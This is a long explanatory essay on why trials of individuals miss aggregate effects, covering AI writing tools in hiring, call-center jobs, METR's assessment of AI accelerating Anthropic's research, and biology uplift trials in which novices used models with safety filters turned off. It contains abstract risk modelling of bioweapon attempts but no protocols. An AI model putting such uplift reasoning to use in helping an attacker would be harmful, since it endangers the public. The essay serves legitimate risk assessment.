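Economists measured this kind of interference long before job seekers used chatbots. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) studied a French program in which private agencies gave intensive job counseling to young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered counseling (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose which individuals would get the offer.

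Eight months later, among people who had no job at the start, those with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have stable work than job seekers in the same areas without one. An ordinary trial would have reported this as the program's effect. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have stable work than job seekers in areas with no program. People with an offer were ahead of job seekers in those areas by about 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

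The 2.1-point loss is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The theory also predicts that people without an offer do worse as more of their peers get one, but the researchers could not show this. The experiment may not have been able to detect it. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of them with an offer from 25% to 75% changed the treatment of less than a tenth of all young job seekers.

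The losses were clearest where jobs were scarce. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials of social programs, people in the most competitive job markets who were not offered the program were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have stable work than people in areas without it. After twelve months, those who were offered the program no longer had an advantage over local peers who were not.

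How much one applicant's success reduces the others' chances depends on whether employers create more jobs when people search harder. The example of 1,000 applicants assumes that they create none. In many standard models of the labor market, they create enough to absorb the extra applicants. Crépon and colleagues also cite an evaluation of a British program for young unemployed people that found no significant effect on those outside it. A benefit found in a trial of job seekers therefore might not disappear when everyone uses the tool, but a trial within one labor market can't show whether it will.

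### When wages adjust

People can also affect each other through prices, even if they never apply for the same job. A partial-equilibrium effect is what a treatment does while wages, prices and everyone else's behavior stay the same. A general-equilibrium effect includes the changes in wages, prices and behavior that follow when many people get the treatment.

A change that affects a few people can have a greatly different effect when it applies to everyone. In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), Heckman, Lochner and Taber used a model of the US economy to simulate a $500 increase in the college tuition subsidy. Attendance rose by 5.3% with wages held fixed, but by only 0.46% when wages could adjust. As more people graduate, graduates' pay falls relative to other workers' pay, so the subsidy draws fewer people to college.

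This result depends on people anticipating how wages will change. When the researchers instead assumed that students were shortsighted, the immediate rise in attendance was much closer to the larger figure. Small trials can't show which response to expect, because they don't change wages. A worker who learns to use AI well might similarly earn a wage premium that disappears once most colleagues have learned too.

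### Job applications written with AI

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a real experiment similar to the example of the 1,000 applicants. It included 480,948 people who joined an online labor market in the summer of 2021. Half of them got software that corrected their spelling and grammar and suggested clearer wording. They were 8% more likely to find work than the other half, and employers were just as satisfied with them afterward.

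The researchers say they can't tell how much of this gain came at the expense of other job seekers. They expect each of those people to lose little, because newcomers compete with the many established workers on the platform. But if the losses fall mostly on people outside the experiment, comparing its two groups won't reveal them. The net gain across all job seekers could be zero, or it could be positive if clearer resumes help employers find suitable people for jobs they would otherwise have left unfilled.

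Later AI tools write the whole application, which can change what employers learn from it. Economists call something a signal if it is hard to produce, but less hard for able people. A carefully tailored cover letter used to be a signal because writing one took effort, and weaker candidates were less likely to bother. If anyone can produce such a letter with one click, employers can no longer use it to tell stronger candidates from weaker ones.

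Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the freelancing site Freelancer.com, where most bids were between $30 and $250. They used a language model to score how well each application was tailored to the job. Before language models became common, a score one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of winning as much as bidding $26 less. Afterward, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

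Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on the market by building a model of hiring from the earlier data and removing written applications from it. Without them, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, partly because workers could compete only on price and their past record. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even after counting the time they saved on writing, while employers gained slightly. A tool that helps each applicant who uses it could therefore harm applicants as a whole.

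*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the same site after it gave workers on certain membership plans a tool that writes cover letters in April 2023. Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, or about 0.4 percentage points, though this result did not hold in all of the study's checks. Across the market, the link between tailoring a cover letter and hearing back weakened by 52%.

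The link weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so they seem to have become more skeptical of all letters. This is interference, since people who didn't use the tool benefited less from their own careful writing. Some of them may have used ChatGPT, however, which would make the effect on letters written without any AI harder to determine.

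Cui and colleagues found no visible change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled, unlike in the simulation. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the simulation removed the signal completely, while the site's tool wrote only about 17% of the letters in the study. The study also followed the market for only five months after the launch. Employers began to rely more on workers' past ratings, and the link between ratings and hearing back grew by 22%. In the simulation, ratings and other visible facts were poor substitutes for the signal because they explained only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability.

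If employers generally respond by relying on past work, people with a long record will benefit and newcomers will find it harder to get started. Freelancer.com displays detailed reviews of its workers, but someone applying for a first job has none.

### Better stories that are more alike

People can also lose something as a group without competing with each other. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote without help, some could request one idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers could use AI.

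In Doshi and Hauser's study, access to five AI-generated ideas raised the ratings of people's stories by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories by people with access to AI were more similar to each other. On the researchers' measure of similarity, the increase was about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves the group worse off.

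Diversity is a property of a collection, so rating stories one at a time can't measure it. The novelty ratings might change if every writer used AI. Each rater read only six stories, drawn at random from those written with and without AI. Someone who read hundreds of AI-assisted stories might notice that they resemble each other and find each one less novel.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of six comparisons with about 1,000 participants, also found that people's ideas were substantially less diverse with AI, by about 0.9 standard deviations. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analyzed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but their work was concentrated on fewer topics, mostly ones with plenty of data. These scientists may have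 been more productive anyway, so the threefold difference does not measure AI's effect.

How much a loss of diversity matters depends on what the ideas are for. A company that needs one decent slogan may not care that its competitors' slogans are similar, but a research field looking for a new approach could lose a lot if everyone starts from the same few ideas.

### From faster workers to employment and wages

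When AI makes workers more productive, people often infer that employers will need fewer of them. Whether they do depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. (This is different from the elasticity of substitution between tasks or inputs.) If workers become G times as productive, the price falls in proportion and the elasticity is e, then employment changes by a factor of

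G^(e − 1)

The table applies this to a 15% rise in productivity.

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −13% |
| 0.5 | +7% | −7% |
| 1 | +15% | none |
| 2 | +32% | +15% |

When the elasticity is above 1, higher productivity increases employment. This resembles the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. The formula assumes that companies pass on all their savings as lower prices. If they keep some as profit, or if wages are only part of their costs, prices fall by less and employment is lower than in the table.

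Customer support is a good test because researchers have measured AI's effect on individual workers there. In the customer-support study that Acemoglu used, as Imas recounts, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant. On average, agents resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour, and less experienced agents resolved 30% to 35% more. The most skilled agents gained little, and in some cases the quality of their work fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of the best agents.

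The 15% gain alone is compatible with every row of the table. It also doesn't determine whether wages rise or fall. An assistant that brings beginners close to the level of experienced agents makes each beginner more valuable, but also lets more people do the job well. Competition among them could hold pay down even if employment grows.

Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries the company studied, half of the workers who left call centers went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

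It would be a mistake to combine a 15% gain in productivity with a 5.3% fall in employment to calculate an elasticity, which would be about 0.6. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an assistant that helps human agents, whereas many companies now use chatbots that answer customers without an agent. Not every call center uses either, and employment also depends on economic conditions and on where companies put their call centers.

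AI may itself affect that last choice. Fortune (2026) cites research finding that an early translation feature on eBay increased exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington suggests that AI could likewise make it easier to hire workers in other countries. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that call-center employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, while large US companies cut thousands of support jobs at home.

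Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the doubling is weak evidence of an AI effect. But Philippine contact centers and related firms have kept growing, adding about 60,000 workers in 2025 by their industry association's count (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, November 2026). Researchers who study only US call centers could mistake jobs that moved abroad for jobs that disappeared, and those who study only the Philippines could mistake the same jobs for newly created ones.

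### What comparisons of young workers leave out

Young workers gain the most from AI in many trials but may be the first to lose jobs to it. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not visibly fallen.

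Other studies found less evidence that AI is reducing hiring. Statistics Canada reported in November 2026 that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Imas describes a 2026 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, in which workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut employment or early-career hiring compared with other workplaces.

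Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. If a firm with 1,000 employees usually hires 50 graduates a year and now hires 25, graduate hiring has halved, but the firm is only 2.5% smaller after a year. A change can therefore appear in hiring figures well before it appears in headcount. The studies also cover different countries and define exposure to AI differently.

AI could also reduce entry-level hiring without doing the work of entry-level employees. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) studied programmers' public work after the launch of GitHub Copilot. Senior developers with high exposure to AI wrote more code, while juniors moved toward more original projects. Ye's explanation is that competent code is no longer strong evidence of a beginner's ability, so juniors try to show it in other ways. Employers who can't tell which beginners are good may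 prefer to hire experienced people, even if AI would have helped the beginners more.

Even if researchers agreed on the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs, they could not infer from it how many jobs AI had created or destroyed in total. If each group starts with 100,000 young workers, the following outcomes would all produce a gap of about 19%.

| What happens | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Total |
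|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs disappear and other jobs don't change | 81,000 | 100,000 | 181,000 |
| Young people move from exposed jobs to other jobs | 89,500 | 110,500 | 200,000 |
| Both kinds of jobs disappear | 69,000 | 85,000 | 154,000 |

In the second case, AI has not reduced employment, and the comparison double-counts each person who moves, once as a loss in exposed jobs and once as a gain elsewhere. In the third, people who lose exposed jobs might spend less in shops and restaurants, which then hire fewer young people, and the comparison would miss those losses. AI could also raise employment in both groups, but by less in exposed jobs, and the gap would be just as large.

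The less exposed jobs are a poor control group because AI affects them too. Heckman and colleagues identified the same problem in their simulation, where the tuition subsidy changed the wages of people who would never have gone to college. Those wages therefore could not show what would have happened without the subsidy. The Danish comparison of workplaces has the same weakness, since it would miss an effect that reached every workplace equally.

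To estimate the total effect, economists have to add a model of how workers and spending move between jobs, or compare whole labor markets with different levels of AI use, as the French experiment did with job counseling. National employment figures include every effect of AI on employment, but also the effects of interest rates, trade and everything else that influences hiring.

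## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

AI companies use their own models to do research. If this speeds up the work of building better AI, each new generation of models could arrive sooner than the last, with less time to test it. Most public evidence on how much the models help is about code and individual researchers. To draw a conclusion about AI progress from it, one has to argue that more code makes researchers more productive, that more productive researchers speed up research, and that faster research speeds up progress.

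Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, sets a formal threshold for faster AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version in force since July 2026 says Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models' capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to, say, faster growth in computing power.

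### Eight times as much code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also found that human code review had become a bottleneck.

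Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes may well have been valuable, but Anthropic had put off this kind of work, so it presumably didn't think they were worth four years of an engineer's time.

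Anthropic also polled 130 research employees in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

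Surveys like this can also give false reassurance. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a staff survey as part of its case that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence. It objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

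### What "four times as productive" could mean

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, an April report on the model's abilities and risks, also gives a figure of 4 times for productivity. The company estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would mean making employees about 40 times as productive.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The post points out that "productivity uplift" can mean several things:

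- **Serial labor acceleration:** AI is as useful as having every employee do everything 4 times faster, including thinking and meetings, but without AI.
- **Parallel labor acceleration:** AI is as useful as having 4 times as many employees with similar skills. This is worth much less, because people have to coordinate and some work can't be split up.
- **Current work acceleration:** Last week's work would have taken 4 times as long without AI. This is close to uplift on new tasks, so it can overstate the gain in value.
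- **Share of work done by AI:** AI does three-quarters of the work, for example by writing three-quarters of the code. It is hard to convert this into any of the other measures.

Greenblatt's conversion to AI progress uses serial labor acceleration. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them 4 times faster doesn't make research 4 times faster. If labor becomes L times faster and the computing power for experiments grows C-fold, the speedup of research is roughly

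R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

With L = 4 and no extra computing power, R is 4^0.55, or about 2.15. But research is only one source of better models. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which this calculation assumes grow at their old pace. The speedup of progress is then

P = ⅔ × R + ⅓

or about 1.75. A fourfold gain in labor therefore falls short of doubling AI progress, but not by much.

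The result depends heavily on the exponent for labor, which nobody has measured well. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table gives the speedup of overall progress for three values.

| Speedup of labor | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 40 times | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

The top row is Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess about the effect of Mythos Preview. The bottom row is the uplift that Anthropic seemed to think a doubling would require. With an exponent of 0.55, a speedup of about 5.3 times would be enough, and even with an exponent of 0.3, about 21 times would be enough. Greenblatt doesn't trust the formula for increases above 30-fold, but that can't explain such a large gap. Either Anthropic had a very different model of research, or the fourfold figure in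 its survey didn't refer to serial labor acceleration.

### Estimating researcher uplift from code

Surveys have many problems, so Kwa tried in July to infer researcher uplift from the amount of code instead. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, now produce 8 times as much code and get no help with anything else, the simplest formula gives an uplift of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but the result barely changes when Kwa uses other values in the CES formula. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is of limited use, so researchers would spend less time on coding once it got faster. To produce 8 times as much code, they would need AI to make coding about 23 times faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. The uplift would be about 2.75. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend more time on coding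 and would need it to be only 4.8 times faster to produce that much code. The uplift would be about 2.9.

If the elasticity were as low as 0.3, AI would have to make coding 114 times faster and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. Yet Demirer and his colleagues estimated an even lower elasticity for open-source software, 0.25. AI research may differ from other software, or their estimate may be too low. Anthropic's staff may also write more code than is useful, in which case the eightfold figure exaggerates the gain.

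Kwa takes seriously the possibility that AI uses more lines to do the same thing, as it seems to have done in METR's first trial, where developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines with AI. Dividing the eightfold output per person by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much code as before. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, researcher uplift is between about 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level between late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

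The extra code may also do things that hardly matter. Kwa reports that METR staff now build tools they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project. People may also write code with AI because it is fun.

Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions. Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one metric. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the true increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. That would reduce researcher uplift to about 1.6 in Kwa's simplest formula. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times faster, an uplift of 2.8 would become 3.2.

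In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.8 for researchers would make research about 1.8 times faster and overall progress about 1.5 times faster. Kwa compares Anthropic's threshold with the research speedup and concludes that an uplift of about 3.5 would reach it. But the threshold is about overall progress, which also depends on the size of training runs, so by Greenblatt's reckoning reaching it would take an uplift of 5.3.

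### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving and then ask why. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. It didn't test the unreleased models itself.

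METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the METR team shared this conclusion.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

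When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. In either case, a doubling at Anthropic doesn't show that the whole industry has sped up as much.

A faster trend is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots the index and finds that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. Either way, the past year's progress is the same, but if part of it was a one-time jump, a forecast that extends the 1.9 figure will be too high.

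Benchmarks might also miss what matters in research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. Naam argues that AI's ability to do OpenAI's real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

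METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration but considers this very uncertain. Anthropic staff disagreed about the share, and one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

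Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These data would connect faster researchers to better models. METR took no payment for the work, but it relies on AI companies for access and acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect that access.

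METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Benzinga (2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic did not believe AI had made its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, but was less confident of this than before. According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

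Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's estimate is too uncertain to determine whether Anthropic has crossed it, particularly because the policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, as METR considers possible, its pace might have doubled since then without reaching twice that fastest rate.

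The August report and the November assessment also use different baselines. One is how fast research would be today without AI, and the other is how fast progress was in the past. Suppose actual progress is twice the old rate. If new ideas have become harder to find, so that progress without AI would have slowed to 80% of the old rate, AI has multiplied progress by 2.5. If extra hiring would instead have raised progress without AI to 120% of the old rate, AI has multiplied it by only about 1.7.

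### April and November

In April, Anthropic said it was "well short" of an AI-driven doubling of progress. METR's November estimate doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it covers the rate of progress in October, after Anthropic had developed several stronger models. The April statement was also only about acceleration caused by AI, whereas the index measures progress from every cause. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Progress could already have been much faster in April even if AI's contribution was still modest.

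Anthropic's claim that a doubling would take ten times the observed uplift is harder to defend. By October, according to Brinsa, employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Self-reported uplift had therefore roughly tripled since spring, while AI's effect on progress had grown from well short of a doubling to nearly a doubling. The comparison is loose because staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR gave the polls little weight. But if the spring and October uplift figures are at all comparable, the uplift needed for a doubling was much closer to 12 times than to the 40 times implied by Anthropic's claim.

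Cotra reaches a similar figure by working backward from METR's estimate. If the pace of overall progress has doubled while training compute has kept growing at its old pace, algorithms must be improving about 2 to 3 times faster. If labor and computing power for experiments are equally important, labor must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor.

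This roughly agrees with the Slack polls but doesn't strongly confirm either figure. Under Greenblatt's formula, which ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, a 12-fold speedup would make progress almost 3 times faster. Employees may be overestimating their gains, or the formula may give labor too much weight.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an earlier forecast by Greenblatt of a smaller speedup, 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who correctly discounted Anthropic's code and survey figures in the spring could still have badly underestimated what would happen by the fall.

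### Helping with research and directing it

Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound, since better models would speed up researchers further, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. How long the acceleration lasts may depend on whether AI can work out what to try as well as help people test their own ideas.

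AI has done very well on research problems with a clear score. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, researchers and AI agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two people closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

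Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But Anthropic picked those moments because the researcher's choice was poor. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, models did better only about 20% of the time.

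AI can speed up research a great deal without good judgment of this kind. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. It would therefore be a level-of-analysis error to conclude that AI isn't accelerating research because it has weaknesses in judgment. It would also be a level-of-analysis error to take METR's assessment as showing that AI can do research by itself.

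## From biology trials to the risk of a catastrophe

No one has ever deliberately started a pandemic with AI's help, so nobody can check claims about such a catastrophe the way outsiders can check claims about the pace of AI progress, by testing the next few models. Researchers instead run uplift trials on biological tasks. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe from a trial's result requires several quantities that the trial doesn't measure.

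### The chain from attempt to catastrophe

The usual risk model multiplies four quantities:

expected harm per year = N × a × p × H

N is the number of people or groups able and willing to try to cause a catastrophe. The chance that one of them makes an attempt in a given year is a, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage is p, and the harm if it succeeds is H. A biology trial provides evidence about part of p. AI could also change the other quantities, for instance by persuading people to try an attack they had thought too difficult, but a trial with paid volunteers can't detect that.

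The stages of an attempt include planning, obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. If they are independent, p is the product of the chances of passing each one. With five stages at 50% each, p is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If AI raises the chance of passing one stage to 75%, p rises to 4.7%. If AI raises all five chances to 75%, p rises to 23.7%. Researchers who tested only one stage could correctly measure a 1.5-fold gain there even if the gain for the whole attempt were 7.6-fold.

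Because the chances of passing each stage of an attack multiply, raising the chance at any one stage 1.5-fold makes the whole attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed, however hard the other stages are. In production, the times of the steps add up, so under Amdahl's law, making one of five equally long steps 1.5 times faster raises output by only 7%. But if another stage of the attack has a 1% chance, the overall chance stays below 1%. Help could also matter most at that stage, since a 1% chance could rise a hundredfold, while a 50% chance can at most double.

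Saving time can also raise the chance of success. Someone who has a 50% chance of passing a stage on each try has a 75% chance of passing it within two tries. A tool that only left time for a second try at every stage would therefore raise the overall chance from 3.1% to 23.7%.

These figures change a lot if the stages are correlated, as they will be if the same people tend to do well at all of them. Suppose half of the actors are skilled and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the unskilled half pass 10% of the time. The average is still 50% per stage. AI then raises only the unskilled half's chance, to 60%, which brings the average for the stage to 75%.

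| What AI changes | Overall chance if stages are independent | Overall chance with skilled and unskilled actors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| One stage, from an average of 50% to 75% | 4.7% | 29.5% |
| All five stages, from an average of 50% to 75% | 23.7% | 33.4% |

In the last column, nearly all the successes come from skilled actors, so helping the others makes little difference. If AI instead raised the skilled actors' chance from 90% to 98% at every stage, the average per stage would rise only to 54%, but the overall chance would rise from 29.5% to 45%. An average across all participants doesn't show who AI helped, or whether the people it helped at one stage could have passed the others, and the overall chance depends on both.

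### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest public trial of novices doing laboratory work, which took place in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks for five tasks that together model making a virus in a laboratory from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

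The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. They then worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory and had to figure out which of the available materials they needed.

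Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. The confidence interval for the AI group's relative success rate ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the results were compatible with AI making people considerably worse at the work or much better at it.

The other results lean toward a modest benefit from AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

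After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.6. For the three core tasks together, the same model estimated a gain of only 1.3-fold. The effect on this core sequence can't be calculated by cubing 1.4, which would give nearly 3-fold, because the 1.4 is a prediction for a new, typical task.

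The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table compares their predictions with the rates the trial's designers had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

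| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 of them, so the difference from the other groups could be due to chance.

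### High scores and low uplift

Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. METR notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Some people infer from results like this that the models must already be dangerous. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) uses examples of model output to argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

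The models do help novices answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology tasks done at a computer. Those with access to models gave correct answers over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. But the two groups did about equally well on a long-form virology test.

Laboratory work involves difficulties that a written test does not capture. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice whose cells are dying may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells.

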